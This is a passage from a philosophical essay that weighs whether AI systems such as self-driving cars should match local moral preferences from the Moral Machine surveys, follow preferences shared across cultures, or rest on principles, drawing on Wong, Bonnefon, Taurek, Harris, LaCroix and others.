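Many people argue that AI should match the local culture because no morality is uniquely correct, so outsiders shouldn't impose theirs. Most philosophers reject this inference from relativism to tolerance. "People ought to be tolerant" is itself a moral judgment, so a relativist has to say that it may be true for some societies and false for others. If a company came from a society that prized spreading its own values, relativism alone would give it no reason to stop.

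Wong has proposed two ways to reconnect them. In his early work, he combines relativism with what he calls the justification principle, roughly that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. Suppose one society values free speech above all and another restricts the press for the good of the community. If relativism is true, the first society may have no argument that the second would have reason to accept, since neither logic nor the facts decide between their values. The principle then forbids interference in more cases than it would if there were one true morality. But it binds only people who already accept it, and Wong took it from Kant, who was not a relativist.

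Wong argues in his later work that any adequate morality includes a value he calls accommodation. Serious moral disagreement is inevitable, so people need to keep peaceful relations with those they disagree with, learn from them and compromise. Accommodation would apply to every company in every country. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that support for it comes from the universal limits in Wong's theory, not from the relativist part.

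Neither principle is enough to justify local matching. Tolerance requires leaving other people's practices alone, not building a machine that carries them out. A company that declines to sell a car programmed to prefer executives to homeless people is not coercing anyone. The principles apply more strongly to a company whose cars already dominate a country's roads, because a single worldwide setting would leave the people there with little choice.

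Relativism therefore gives developers much more reason to doubt that their own priorities are correct everywhere than to copy the results of a survey.

### The ethical opt-out

The argument from acceptance avoids these disputes about moral truth. Awad and colleagues worry that the public will reject self-driving cars, and the argument extends this worry to AI in general. In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan call people's refusal to use a machine whose ethics they reject "ethical opt-out". This refusal forfeits the machine's benefits.

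People can opt out in several ways. They can decline to buy a self-driving car, or stay off the organ donor register if they dislike how an algorithm allocates organs. Americans can vote for judges who promise not to use sentencing algorithms, and some people in Britain can take disputes to community bodies such as Sharia councils instead of the courts.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and that replacing every car with a self-driving one would prevent 900 of them. A better ethical rule would raise that to 920. If deaths fall in proportion to the number of cars replaced, and 60 percent of drivers buy the car with the worse rule, those cars prevent 540 deaths. If only 20 percent buy the car with the better rule, those cars prevent 184. The better rule prevents more deaths only if more than about 59 percent of drivers accept it. When most of the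 benefit comes from using the machine at all, a small ethical improvement can easily lead to more deaths than it prevents if fewer people accept it.

This supports local matching only if people in different countries would reject different rules, and if matching their dilemma preferences would prevent that rejection. The best-known evidence on what people would accept makes the second claim doubtful.

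### What people approve of and what they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reported six online surveys of US residents about cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. The table gives some of the main results. All figures except those in the first row are median ratings on a scale up to 100.

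| What respondents judged | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrificing one passenger is more moral than killing ten pedestrians | 182 | 76% agreed |
| Likelihood of buying a car that protects its passengers, with a family member on board | 259 | 50 |
| Likelihood of buying a car that minimizes casualties, with a family member on board | 259 | 19 |
| Likelihood of buying a car if the government does not regulate these decisions | 393 | 59 |
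| Likelihood of buying a car if the government requires it to minimize casualties | 393 | 21 |

Approval of the sacrifice rose with the number of lives it would save, from an average of 23 percent when it would save only one pedestrian. Imagining a family member in the car lowered approval, but the average rating stayed above the middle of the scale.

Another survey asked 267 people to divide 100 points among several algorithms in three separate rounds. They gave the algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars, and 33 for a car they would buy themselves. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because everyone would like the roads to be full of self-sacrificing cars but is tempted to ride in a self-protective one.

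Governments often solve such problems by making cooperation compulsory, for example by requiring children to be vaccinated before they start school. But respondents disliked that solution too. Even when an algorithm would save ten lives, average agreement with enforcing the sacrifice by law was below the midpoint of the scale. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warned that a law requiring cars to minimize casualties might lead to more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

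These figures are stated intentions from people who received 25 cents each, and nobody had to buy anything. The researchers say the gap in purchase ratings reflects opinion at the very beginning of a public issue and might not last. Still, the pattern appeared in several surveys with different questions.

Americans gave different answers about what is moral, what they would buy and what the law should require, which creates a problem for local matching. A company that copied their moral judgments would build the car they said they were less likely to buy. Players of the Moral Machine chose what a car should do, not which car they would buy, and overall they slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers. Matching those answers could lead people to opt out of using the cars, which matching is supposed to prevent.

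A company that cared only about adoption would match buyers' preferences instead. It would protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians, who have no part in the sale and can't opt out of being on the street. Pedestrians can object through politics, but that takes time and requires others to listen. Regulators have stepped in on their behalf before. Bonnefon and colleagues mention that many regulators banned bull bars from the front of vehicles because the bars did disproportionate harm to pedestrians and people in other cars.

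The surveys also don't show whether acceptance varies by country, because all the respondents lived in the United States. A manufacturer can't use the results to predict whether a rule that Americans reject would sell in Brazil or Japan. Differences in AMCEs between countries make it reasonable to expect some variation in public reactions, but a weaker preference in a forced choice is very different from a refusal to buy.

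### Knowing preferences and obeying them

The opt-out argument gives good support to the more modest conclusion that designers and governments need to know what people will accept. Bonnefon and colleagues consider the objection that if ethicists reached a consensus, the right response would be to educate the public instead of adjusting the rules. They say they are "agnostic when it comes to this debate". A government needs to know what public opinion is whether it wants to accommodate it or change it.

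Public debate about the rules for self-driving cars seems unlikely by itself to make people opt out of the technology, though an unpopular rule at the end of the debate still might. In a survey for the same chapter, researchers randomly assigned respondents to read about self-driving car dilemmas either before or after answering questions about their attitudes. Among the 264 who had never heard of such dilemmas, reading about them first made no detectable difference to how safe they thought the cars were or whether they would buy one.

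How far to accommodate public opinion depends on what is at stake. If people in a country would reject a car because it drives too close to cyclists by local standards, increasing the distance does little harm. If they would buy only a car that sacrifices the poor first, the benefit of wider adoption must be weighed against the wrong done to the people who would bear the risk. The opt-out argument is a reason to include adoption in that comparison, but it doesn't determine how much weight adoption should have.

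### Clustered extrapolated volition

Some defenders of local matching have aims beyond making machines that sell. Sołoducha (2022), in *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project*, proposes that autonomous machines follow a "clustered" version of coherent extrapolated volition, an idea the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. Roughly, Yudkowsky's idea is that a very capable AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, to the extent that those improved wishes agree. For example, a passenger who tells a car to turn left to reach a hospital that is actually on the right would want to turn right if she knew where it was. "Extrapolated" refers to improving people's wishes in this way, and "coherent" refers to the agreement among them.

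Sołoducha argues for the clustered version on grounds of trust. Machines that learn statistically from human behavior can at best imitate the majority, which he considers too low a moral standard. Designers could program in abstract principles instead, but people might see this as "usurpation", an arbitrary imposition by those in power. He thinks this danger is greatest in modern societies, where trust is what the sociologist Anthony Giddens calls active trust, meaning that people keep checking whether others deserve it. The people who live with a machine therefore have to find its morality convincing, and Sołoducha concludes that it should be based on research into their views.

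He treats the Moral Machine as an attempt to carry out Yudkowsky's project, and its three clusters as a reason to give up on a single answer for all of humanity. Under his approach, designers would build machines with an open architecture that could load different decision patterns for different places or users. He also asked 34 students whether a car should follow their own preferences or those of local residents, and they split almost evenly. He doesn't claim that the sample is representative, and it can't settle whose preferences the car should follow.

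The weak point in Sołoducha's argument is his reading of "extrapolated". He takes it to mean statistical extrapolation, in which researchers collect answers from a sample and infer what a larger population prefers. That shows what people want now, whereas Yudkowsky's idea concerns what they would want if they were better informed. Sołoducha sees a paradox in criticizing machines for their statistical methods and then using statistics to find a morality for them. He answers that we can reason inductively from facts about people's preferences to norms, even though the step isn't logically valid. But induction from a sample supports predictions about what other people would choose, and it doesn't explain why a car should follow those choices.

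A more faithful version would follow what people in each country would favor after learning about real crash risks, hearing from those who would bear them, and checking their answers against their other commitments. This would also give relativists the kind of standard they need, one close to what reasonable and well-informed members of a society would accept. It is probably the most defensible form of local matching. The Moral Machine data can't supply it, because the game did nothing to inform players or have them reconsider their choices. And if better information brought countries' views closer together, a method designed to respect their differences would lead to much the same rule everywhere.

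### The argument from humility

Even if there is a single correct answer about whether to spare one child or two elderly people, a developer still has to know what it is. If people in another culture have the same facts, reason just as carefully and reach a different answer, the developer has no independent reason to think that they, rather than the developer, are wrong. Overruling them would require such a reason, so the developer should leave their answer in place.

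The argument from humility draws on what Wong calls moral ambivalence, the experience of disagreeing with someone, seeing that the person is still reasonable, and becoming less sure that we alone are right. Wong uses this experience as evidence for relativism, but the argument from humility doesn't require relativism, since someone who believes in universal moral truth can also doubt having found it.

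The case for matching the local culture is most convincing when people share the same values but disagree about which should take priority. A developer of self-driving cars in California may think a car should save two people rather than one child. If people in Colombia have heard the argument for that view and still put the child first, the developer has little basis for overruling them except a different intuition. Asking them before programming the car seems better than relying on the intuitions of the company's employees.

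The argument is weaker when the developer can identify a likely source of error. Defenders of universal moral truth often attribute disagreement to prejudice, self-interest or factual mistakes, and a developer who finds good evidence of one of these has reason to doubt the local answer. Some moral questions also leave no room for reasonable disagreement. Philippa Foot came to accept that some moral judgments are true only relative to a society's standards, but she still held that the Nazi attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong in an absolute sense.

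A developer who defers to a country out of humility has the same reason not to overrule a minority within it, if that minority is just as informed and reasonable as the majority. Such a developer might therefore prefer to reproduce the spread of people's answers instead of always following the majority.

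## The case for following only what nearly all cultures share

The convergence view holds that an AI should follow moral preferences that point the same way in almost every country and ignore local ones. This gives developers who hesitate to overrule other cultures an alternative to copying each one. A self-driving car would follow the same rules in Colombia, Japan and Germany. Its manufacturer wouldn't have to decide which group counts as the local culture, and nobody's chances of being spared in a crash would change at a border.

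### Which preferences qualify

The shared preferences usually proposed are the three that Awad and colleagues called "building blocks": sparing humans, sparing more lives and sparing the young. The team was somewhat encouraged by the relative agreement across broad regions of the world, and wrote that the journey to a consensual machine ethics was "not doomed from the start". Someone who holds the convergence view goes further and says AI should follow these three preferences.

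The preferences for sparing law-abiding pedestrians and people of higher status are just as widespread as these three, and the preference for sparing women is nearly as widespread, so the direction of a preference isn't enough to single out the three. An AI that followed every near-universal preference would spare an executive before a homeless person.

Awad and colleagues chose their three preferences because they were the strongest worldwide. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, object that the order of strength differs between regions. They write that the preference for the young is weaker than the preference for the law-abiding in the Eastern cluster. This claim is hard to reconcile with the national figures, since the lowest AMCEs for sparing the young are around 0.4 and the highest for sparing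 the law-abiding are only slightly above that. Savulescu and colleagues may have read the published z-scores as measures of strength, when they actually compare countries with one another.

Their other, more serious objection is that some preferences should not guide policy however strong they are, such as a preference for saving one's own ethnic group. The Moral Machine didn't cover ethnicity, but in smaller trolley studies, many people put compatriots before foreigners. So a defender of the convergence view who keeps the preference for saving the young and drops the one for saving executives needs a reason other than how widely each preference is shared, and probably other than how strong it is.

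### The trolley problem in 42 countries

Better evidence of a shared moral pattern comes from a study that left out age, status and gender. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the answers of 70,000 people to three versions of the trolley problem. They answered between June 2017 and March 2019 in a separate "Classic" mode of the Moral Machine website, which showed each participant all three versions in random order. In each, an empty boxcar is rolling towards five people, and participants decide what a man in blue should do.

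- In Switch, he can divert the boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person.
- In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five. If he diverts the boxcar, it will kill one person there and grind to a halt, which is why it won't reach the others.
- In Footbridge, he can push a large person off a bridge. The boxcar will hit that person and slow down before it reaches the five.

In each dilemma, the man can save five people by doing something that kills one. In Switch, the death is a side effect of saving the five. In Footbridge, it is the means of saving them, and he has to use force against the victim. Loop requires no such force, and many people find it hard to decide whether the death is intended or only foreseen.

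Awad and colleagues surveyed at least 200 people in each of the 42 countries, and in every country participants endorsed the sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge. The averages across countries were 81, 72 and 51 percent. An earlier project with much smaller samples covered 19 countries. In two of them, participants endorsed the sacrifice slightly more often in Loop than in Switch, but neither difference was statistically significant.

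Americans were much more willing to sacrifice one person than people in China or Japan were. But willingness in the United States is among the highest in the West, and willingness in China and Japan is among the lowest in the East, so studies that compared only those countries probably exaggerated the gap between East and West. Willingness also varies widely within Asia.

Awad and colleagues propose that part of the variation comes from relational mobility, or how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones. Other research has found that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others. People with few chances to replace a lost friend risk more by voicing an opinion that alienates friends, so they may avoid expressing it or even come to find it unthinkable. Across the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated with endorsing the sacrifice at 0.67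 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. The association remained after the team controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity. Among Asian countries alone, the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.95, although judging by the reported significance levels, they were based on only about six countries.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. Researchers had shown the loss of trust only in Western societies with high relational mobility, but the explanation depends on it also occurring in other societies. Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the study, said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was still too early to draw a clear causal link.

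The word "universal" also needs some qualification. None of the 42 countries is in Africa, and only Turkey has a Muslim majority. Among the roughly 20,000 participants who described themselves, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were under 32 and 73 percent had been to college. The study is good evidence that young, educated internet users in many countries share an ordering, but weaker evidence about older generations.

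### Shared direction and shared strength

Two countries can agree about a moral question in several ways. They can rank a set of acts in the same order, as all 42 countries did. They can lean the same way on a particular choice, as nearly all countries do in favoring the young. Or they can hold a preference equally strongly, which is rare in either dataset.

Cultures can rank the dilemmas in the same order and still disagree about what a machine should do. Everyone may agree that pushing someone off a bridge is harder to accept than flipping a switch. But an average of 51 percent approved of pushing in Footbridge, and countries differed widely, so the majority almost certainly favors pushing in some places and opposes it in others. Awad and colleagues also found that the gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among countries with larger samples, which suggests that culture strongly influences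 the Footbridge answers. The gap between Switch and Loop varied less as samples grew.

The Footbridge result also limits one of the three building blocks, "spare more lives." Players of the car game favored saving more lives in every country, but about half of the people who considered the footbridge would not kill one person to save five. The principle is therefore near-universal as a rule for choosing between two groups in a car's path, but not as a general instruction. An AI that applied it to medicine might recommend killing one patient to give the organs to five others.

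Many apparent moral universals turn out to be narrower when researchers look closely. For example, Awad and colleagues note that most people think harming someone by accident is less bad than doing it on purpose, but that this distinction matters less in some cultures and disappears in some small-scale societies. Similarly, every culture forbids some killing, but cultures disagree about what counts as self-defense or provocation and which crimes deserve death.

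### Agreement as evidence of truth

One reason for an AI to follow a preference that nearly all cultures share is that agreement may be evidence of moral truth. If people with different religions, histories and forms of government reach the same judgment, the best explanation might be that the judgment is correct. Savulescu and colleagues accept a cautious version of this argument. They hold that an intuition can help justify a moral view, and that acceptance across cultures is often thought to strengthen it, but that the intuition no longer supports the view if it turns out to come from prejudice or bias.

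A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose a moral question has two possible answers, A and B, and at the start each seems equally likely to be right. Ten traditions consider the question independently, each with a 60 percent chance of reaching the right answer, and all ten choose A. The odds that A is right are then

(0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

which is a probability of about 98 percent. Now add a 1 percent chance that all ten have a bias that would lead them to A whether or not it was right. The odds become

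(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6¹⁰) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 1.6 to 1

and the probability that A is right falls to about 61 percent. Ten independent traditions with such modest accuracy would very rarely be unanimous, so when they are, even an unlikely bias becomes a serious explanation. The result is much less fragile if the traditions are reliable. If each has a 90 percent chance of being right, the same risk of bias leaves A with a probability of about 97 percent.

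Countries in the Moral Machine data share films, schoolbooks, trade and colonial history, so they are not independent in the way the first calculation assumes. France groups with its former territories, which suggests that moral preferences spread through such ties. All the players also answered the same questions in the same game.

Awad and colleagues attribute the shared ordering in trolley responses to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. If they are right, agreement across 42 countries is closer to one piece of evidence than to 42 independent ones. The shared processes may still be reliable, as are the abilities people everywhere use to count and recognize faces. But surveying more people who have these processes can't show that they are reliable about morality, so that requires other evidence.

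Another reason for caution is that the convergence view removes prejudices peculiar to one region but keeps those found everywhere. Savulescu and colleagues point out that people once widely accepted the subordination of women, the superiority of white people and the persecution of heretics, and that some such views were almost universal. They add that moral progress may have come from using reason and ethical theory to challenge common intuitions. An AI that followed the near-universal preferences of an earlier century would have helped keep women subordinate, and comparing cultures would not have exposed the mistake because so few dissented.

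A defender can reply that this was never real agreement, because the people who recorded a society's opinions were mostly powerful men who seldom asked women. That is a good reply, and it suggests a stricter test. Agreement counts for more when the people a preference would disadvantage also hold it, and when those who hold it don't stand to gain from it.

### Agreement as common ground

The convergence view has another justification, which holds even if the shared preferences are mistaken. People who disagree about religion and morality still have to live under common rules, and it seems fairer to base those rules on what everyone can accept. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "overlapping consensus" for agreement in which people with different doctrines endorse the same political principles, each for reasons from their own doctrine. Savulescu and colleagues use the idea to explain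 why a policy that fits several moral theories has more legitimacy than a policy that fits only one, since its supporters can justify it to more people.

Human rights are the most familiar example. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with no votes against and eight abstentions. A Catholic may support the right to life because God created human beings, and an atheist because people want to go on living, but they can agree to forbid murder without settling that disagreement.

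Making the same choice in an online game shows much less agreement. Two players may both spare a child rather than an 80-year-old, one because the child has more years left to live and the other because adults have a duty to protect children. They might disagree about a choice between people aged 25 and 60, since the duty to protect children would not apply. A rule based on their shared answer would fail once the machine met a case where their reasons led to different choices.

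General values are better candidates for an overlapping consensus than preferences about dilemmas. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), a paper by researchers at universities, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. It suggests that organizations could anchor AI to values that recur across many cultures, such as bodily and psychological safety and the ability to form relationships, exercise agency, make sense of one's life and take part in a moral community.

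Laukkonen and colleagues then question their own proposal. They write that not everyone accepts these values, and that people who do may interpret them very differently. Some political and cultural traditions rank certain values below collective stability, ideological purity or the authority of institutions. They conclude that developers can't rely on "the naive assumption of global consensus", and that any attempt to align an AI reflects a cultural perspective that some people will find harmful.

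They would anchor AI to values that embrace liberty and pluralism, or at least don't rule them out, so that communities can keep deliberating and changing. They acknowledge that where values are fundamentally opposed, designing an AI unavoidably involves a moral choice. Choosing liberty and pluralism may well be right, but agreement among cultures can't justify it, because some of the traditions they describe would reject it. The general values are also little help in a crash, where everyone at risk has an interest in bodily safety and a car can protect some people only at the expense of others.

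### Sparing the young

The preference for the young is near-universal, but it conflicts with Germany's ban on distinctions by age. Savulescu and colleagues assessed the preference under three moral theories. Utilitarians, who want to produce as much well-being as possible, favor younger people because the young usually have more of their lives ahead. Contractualists in Rawls's tradition ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. This approach would plausibly favor the young too, since a young person has had less life and stands to lose more of it. Age is irrelevant on a Kantian view that every human being has equal dignity.

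Even people who consider how long someone has left to live don't always decide on that basis. In a study that Savulescu and colleagues describe, participants chose which of two infants to save when resources were scarce. They favored the infant who would live longer if the difference in life expectancy was large, but tended to prefer tossing a coin if it was small, such as 40 years against 41. The rule "spare the young" is too crude to capture that pattern. A car following it would favor a 40-year-old over a 41-year-old, which hardly anyone seems to want.

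The preference for sparing the young also doesn't clearly pass the stricter test of agreement. Older people would be harmed by it, and few of them took part in the Moral Machine. Those who did also leaned towards sparing the young, which is some evidence that they agree. But the game never let players decline to choose by age, so their answers can't show that they wanted age to count.

### Preferring humans to animals

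Players everywhere spared humans more often than pets, and Germany's code also puts human life first. But every player was human, so if people are biased in favor of their own species, adding countries to the sample would not reveal it.

Savulescu and colleagues think future generations may come to see the priority we give to humans as a prejudice. Laukkonen and colleagues likewise write that defining flourishing in strictly human terms is becoming untenable as scientists learn more about animal minds. They want AI developers to weigh human prosperity against the welfare of other species.

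None of this proves that a car should treat a pedestrian and a dog alike. Some reasons to save the pedestrian don't depend on species. The pedestrian probably has long-term plans, for instance, and may have children to support. If those reasons are good, they would justify the preference even if half the world rejected it, so the survey adds very little to them. The survey also leaves open how much risk a car should impose on its passengers to avoid killing an animal, a choice cars are likely to face far more often.

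### Taurek on whether the numbers count

Some philosophers dispute even the preference for saving more lives, which looks like the safest of the three. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argues that we have no duty to save a larger group merely because it is larger. In his central example, David needs all of a scarce drug to survive, while five other people each need only a fifth of it. According to Taurek, someone who has the drug may give it to David.

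One of his arguments, as the university teaching notes *Taurek’s Three Arguments* reconstruct it, runs roughly as follows:

1. If David owned the drug, he would be permitted to take it himself and let the five die.
2. If a person may do something alone, that person may also do it with someone else's help.
3. So David and a helper may together save David.
4. If they may do so together, the helper may simply give David the drug.
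5. Therefore, the helper has no duty to save the five.

This rests on Taurek's view that a benevolent person takes up the perspective of the one in danger. From David's perspective, his own death is the worse outcome, and each of the five sees their own death the same way. No one suffers all five deaths. Taurek denies that concern for people works like concern for valuable objects. In a museum fire, it makes sense to save five fine paintings rather than one because we want as many valuable objects as possible to survive.

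Taurek's position is easy to exaggerate. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, explains that Taurek doesn't permit us to save nobody when we could easily save someone, or to save only one member of a group when we could save another without further sacrifice. Taurek says that he would flip a coin between David and the five, to give each person an equal chance, but he doesn't say that everyone must.

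The best-known reply appeals to equality. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Frances Kamm developed the point with an argument about ties. Suppose a boat can rescue either Al or Bob, with no reason to favor either. If Cait is stranded with Bob and the rescuers still treat the choice as a tie, her life has made no difference to their decision. Counting her equally seems to require them to save Bob and Cait.

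Muñoz thinks this reply assumes too much. He compares the two positions with voting rules. Under majority rule, one more vote breaks a tie, while under unanimity rule every voter has a veto, so one more vote on either side may change nothing. But both rules treat voters equally, because the result never depends on which person casts which vote. Besides equality, Kamm's argument requires that each person be able to break a tie, and Taurek can reject that requirement without treating anyone as worth less. Muñoz conjectures that no argument can settle whether numbers count without taking one side's theory for granted.

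If he is right, the convergence view might seem to resolve the problem, since most people have no doubt about the answer. In the study of scarce resources, 107 of 109 participants chose to save five lives rather than one, and the other two wanted to toss a coin. Utilitarians and contractualists agree with the 107. Bias is also less of a concern here, because anyone could be in the larger group in an accident. So agreement is better evidence for saving more lives than for sparing the young or putting humans first.

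Agreement across cultures on saving more people doesn't show how far numbers should outweigh other considerations. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, argues that numbers matter but that giving people equal chances also has moral value. Someone who agreed with him could want a self-driving car to favor the larger group but object if the smaller group had no chance of being saved.

### When shared preferences conflict

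In the earlier choice between two elderly pedestrians and one child, the preference for saving more lives conflicts with the preference for saving the young. Both are near-universal, and the preference for humans over animals doesn't help because everyone involved is human. Awad and colleagues open the Moral Machine paper with a similar case, asking whether a car should swerve and hit one jaywalking teenager to spare its three elderly passengers.

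Agreement on the direction of each preference can't settle a dilemma in which two preferences conflict. In the earlier scoring example, the decision depended on whether the extra points for a child exceeded the points for one more person. Everyone could agree that both numbers are above zero and still disagree about which is larger.

Defenders of the convergence view could look for agreement about the trade-offs themselves. The table applies the invented weights from the earlier example to one child and a growing number of elderly pedestrians.

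| Elderly pedestrians against one child | Southern-type car spares | Western-type car spares | Eastern-type car spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | the child | the child | the child |
| Two | the child | the elderly | the elderly |
| Three | the elderly | the elderly | the elderly |

All three cars agree when there is one elderly pedestrian and when there are three, so a single worldwide rule would suit everyone in those cases. If real populations resemble these, trade-offs that nearly all cultures share could determine what a car does in many more accidents than the directions of their preferences alone could. Researchers would have to ask about these trade-offs directly, because a country's AMCEs don't contain them.

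The car would still have to settle the case of two elderly pedestrians by matching local preferences, by following a principle its designers could defend, or by chance.

Laukkonen and colleagues want the AI models that everyone builds on to reflect universal values where possible, and want countries and communities to adapt those models to their own values. Applied to cars, this would allow Colombia and Japan to settle the case of two elderly pedestrians differently, but neither could program a car to kill three children to save one adult. This approach might help because shared preferences would limit local matching instead of replacing it. Somebody would still have to decide which shared preferences should set those limits, since the preference for executives over homeless people is shared too.

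## The case for principles instead of preferences

On the principles-first view, moral or legal principles should govern an AI's conduct, rather than measured preferences. Its defenders think local matching and the convergence view are both wrong to start from what people chose in a survey. The two views differ only over how many countries have to agree. Some defenders argue that a survey can't justify a decision about who dies. Others object to using dilemmas to guide machines morally, or hold that certain standards should apply however many people dislike them.

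### Harris's four steps

The British philosopher John Harris attacked the Moral Machine project in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). He summarizes it as an argument in four steps:

1. Find out what the public would prefer to see happen.
2. Use this to claim that the public accepts those preferences, and to persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars contain the best solutions to life-and-death dilemmas.
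3. Treat the public's agreement as moral permission to act on the preferences.
4. Conclude that manufacturers may program cars to spare or kill people outside them when those deaths would save the car and its occupants.

Harris thinks the project fails at every step, but the third matters most. It moves from "most people here would spare the young", a claim about opinion, to "a car may kill the old to spare the young", a claim about what is permissible. That inference requires a further premise, such as "whatever most people prefer is permissible", which is false if majorities can be wrong.

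A majority can't waive the rights of everyone else, though people can sometimes give permission on their own behalf. A passenger who accepts a risk to herself, for example, has given the manufacturer a reason to impose it. An 80-year-old pedestrian who never played the game has not agreed to any risk, however her neighbors answered.

The four steps are only a partly fair summary of what Awad and colleagues wrote in 2018. The first is accurate. The second is half right, because the team did worry about ethical opt-out but never called the public's preferences the best solutions. The third contradicts their statement that public preferences should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of policy. The fourth is odd because players slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers, so a car that copied their preferences would not put its own occupants first.

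Harris's summary fits the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues much better, because that system turns players' choices into a car's decisions. The two projects shared several designers, so Harris had some reason to suspect that the survey was meant to guide machines. But he attributes one paper's conclusion to another, and even the voting system was only for cases in which the law gives no answer.

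His objection to the third step applies to anyone who treats a country's AMCEs as sufficient grounds for programming a car.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Peterson (2024), in *Embedding Ethics Into Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two meanings of "justification". A propositional justification explains why or how a decision occurred. An ethical justification supports the decision by appealing to norms and values that it would be unreasonable to disregard.

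Suppose a car kills two elderly pedestrians and spares a child, and the victims' families ask the manufacturer why. If the manufacturer replies that 70 percent of people in the country would have done the same, that explains how the car came to make the choice, but the families could still ask why the choice was acceptable. A better answer might mention the years of life the child stood to lose. People could dispute that reason, but it would be just as good or bad if only 40 percent of them agreed with it.

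Peterson also argues against moral relativism on the grounds that people can examine their own culture's values and ask whether they are appropriate. If the values were correct simply because the culture holds them, the question would make no sense. Relativists can reply, as they do about reform, that people criticize some of their culture's values by appealing to its deeper ones. The argument works better against copying survey answers, because players gave those answers without examining their values in this way.

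### Dilemmas as an answer key

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix objects to using moral dilemmas as benchmarks. Machine learning researchers measure progress with benchmarks, each made up of a dataset and a metric for scoring a system's performance on it. For example, a program might correctly label 85 percent of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. That score is informative because whether a photograph shows a dog is a matter of fact.

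Researchers have used moral dilemmas to test machines by collecting people's choices and measuring how closely a machine's choices match the average. A high score shows that the machine agrees with the average respondent. Reading the score as a measure of ethics requires treating survey data as a proxy for moral facts.

Philosophers invented these cases for another purpose. Foot was writing about abortion in 1967, and she used trams partly because people have fewer settled opinions about them. She compared the tram driver with a judge who could prevent a deadly riot by having an innocent person executed. Both could kill one person to save several, yet most readers think the driver may steer towards the one but the judge must not order the execution. The principle of saving the greater number can't explain both reactions.

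Foot's explanation was that duties not to harm people are stricter than duties to help them. The driver will harm someone whatever he does, so he may choose the lesser harm, but the judge would have to break a duty not to kill to help others. According to LaCroix, the proper conclusion of such an exercise is conditional: if you have these intuitions, this is what explains them. He writes that "there is no 'right' and 'wrong' answer in a moral dilemma", so scoring a machine against people's answers is a category mistake.

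That claim is too strong. A case can test a theory only if some verdict about it is credible. If nobody could be right or wrong about the judge, the case would not count against "always save the greater number". In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), the philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair observe that the whole trolley debate assumes that a bystander may divert the trolley but that nobody may push a man off a footbridge to stop it.

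But philosophers hold these verdicts provisionally, while an answer key fixes them. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made the bystander case famous by arguing that the bystander is permitted to turn the trolley, but in 2008, after decades of debate, she concluded that he is not. A benchmark built from the Switch dilemma, where most participants endorsed the sacrifice, would mark her later, more considered view as wrong.

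Someone who denies that there are moral facts could reply that public opinion is the only thing left for AI to match. LaCroix grants that survey data would then be the right tool for measuring social acceptability. He objects that researchers often think they are measuring ethics, and that companies could advertise a car as "ethical" because it scored well on trolley problems. A manufacturer that claimed only to have measured what local people accept would avoid this mistake, but it would still need some other reason to follow their opinion.

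### Uninformed answers

The philosopher Hubert Etienne objects to the quality of the answers. According to Rigley's (2022) summary of his paper, both titled *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, the players were disproportionately tech-savvy and reacted at first sight instead of reasoning, and nobody can be sure that their clicks express what they think is right. Etienne concludes that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge".

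Averaging many poor judgments can produce a good one. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, the average can be very accurate even if most of the guesses are poor, because the errors tend to cancel out. But we know this works because we can weigh the ox, and we have no comparable way to check the answer to a moral question. Errors also don't cancel out when they come from a bias that participants or cultures share. Collecting more responses makes the estimate of public opinion more precise, but it doesn't make that opinion better informed.

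LaCroix reports Etienne's worry that people's answers to such dilemmas may be highly volatile, which would make a rule based on them outdated while the cars are still on the road.

Etienne would instead leave ethical decisions to human drivers, because machines are not moral agents and letting them decide breaks the chain of responsibility. This is hard to apply to a driverless taxi, or to a crash that happens too fast for a person to react. Rigley finds this part of the paper less convincing, since machines may still make morally significant choices even if human ethics is difficult to translate into code.

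### The trade-offs in ordinary driving

Defenders of stylized dilemmas reply that the cases isolate a choice that software makes all the time. Consider a fleet of self-driving cars that overtakes cyclists on narrow roads. The closer a car passes to the cyclist, the greater the danger to the cyclist. The further out it moves, the greater the danger from oncoming traffic. With invented figures, the deaths in a year might be:

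| Setting | Cyclists killed | Passengers killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Pass wide | 10 | 20 | 30 |

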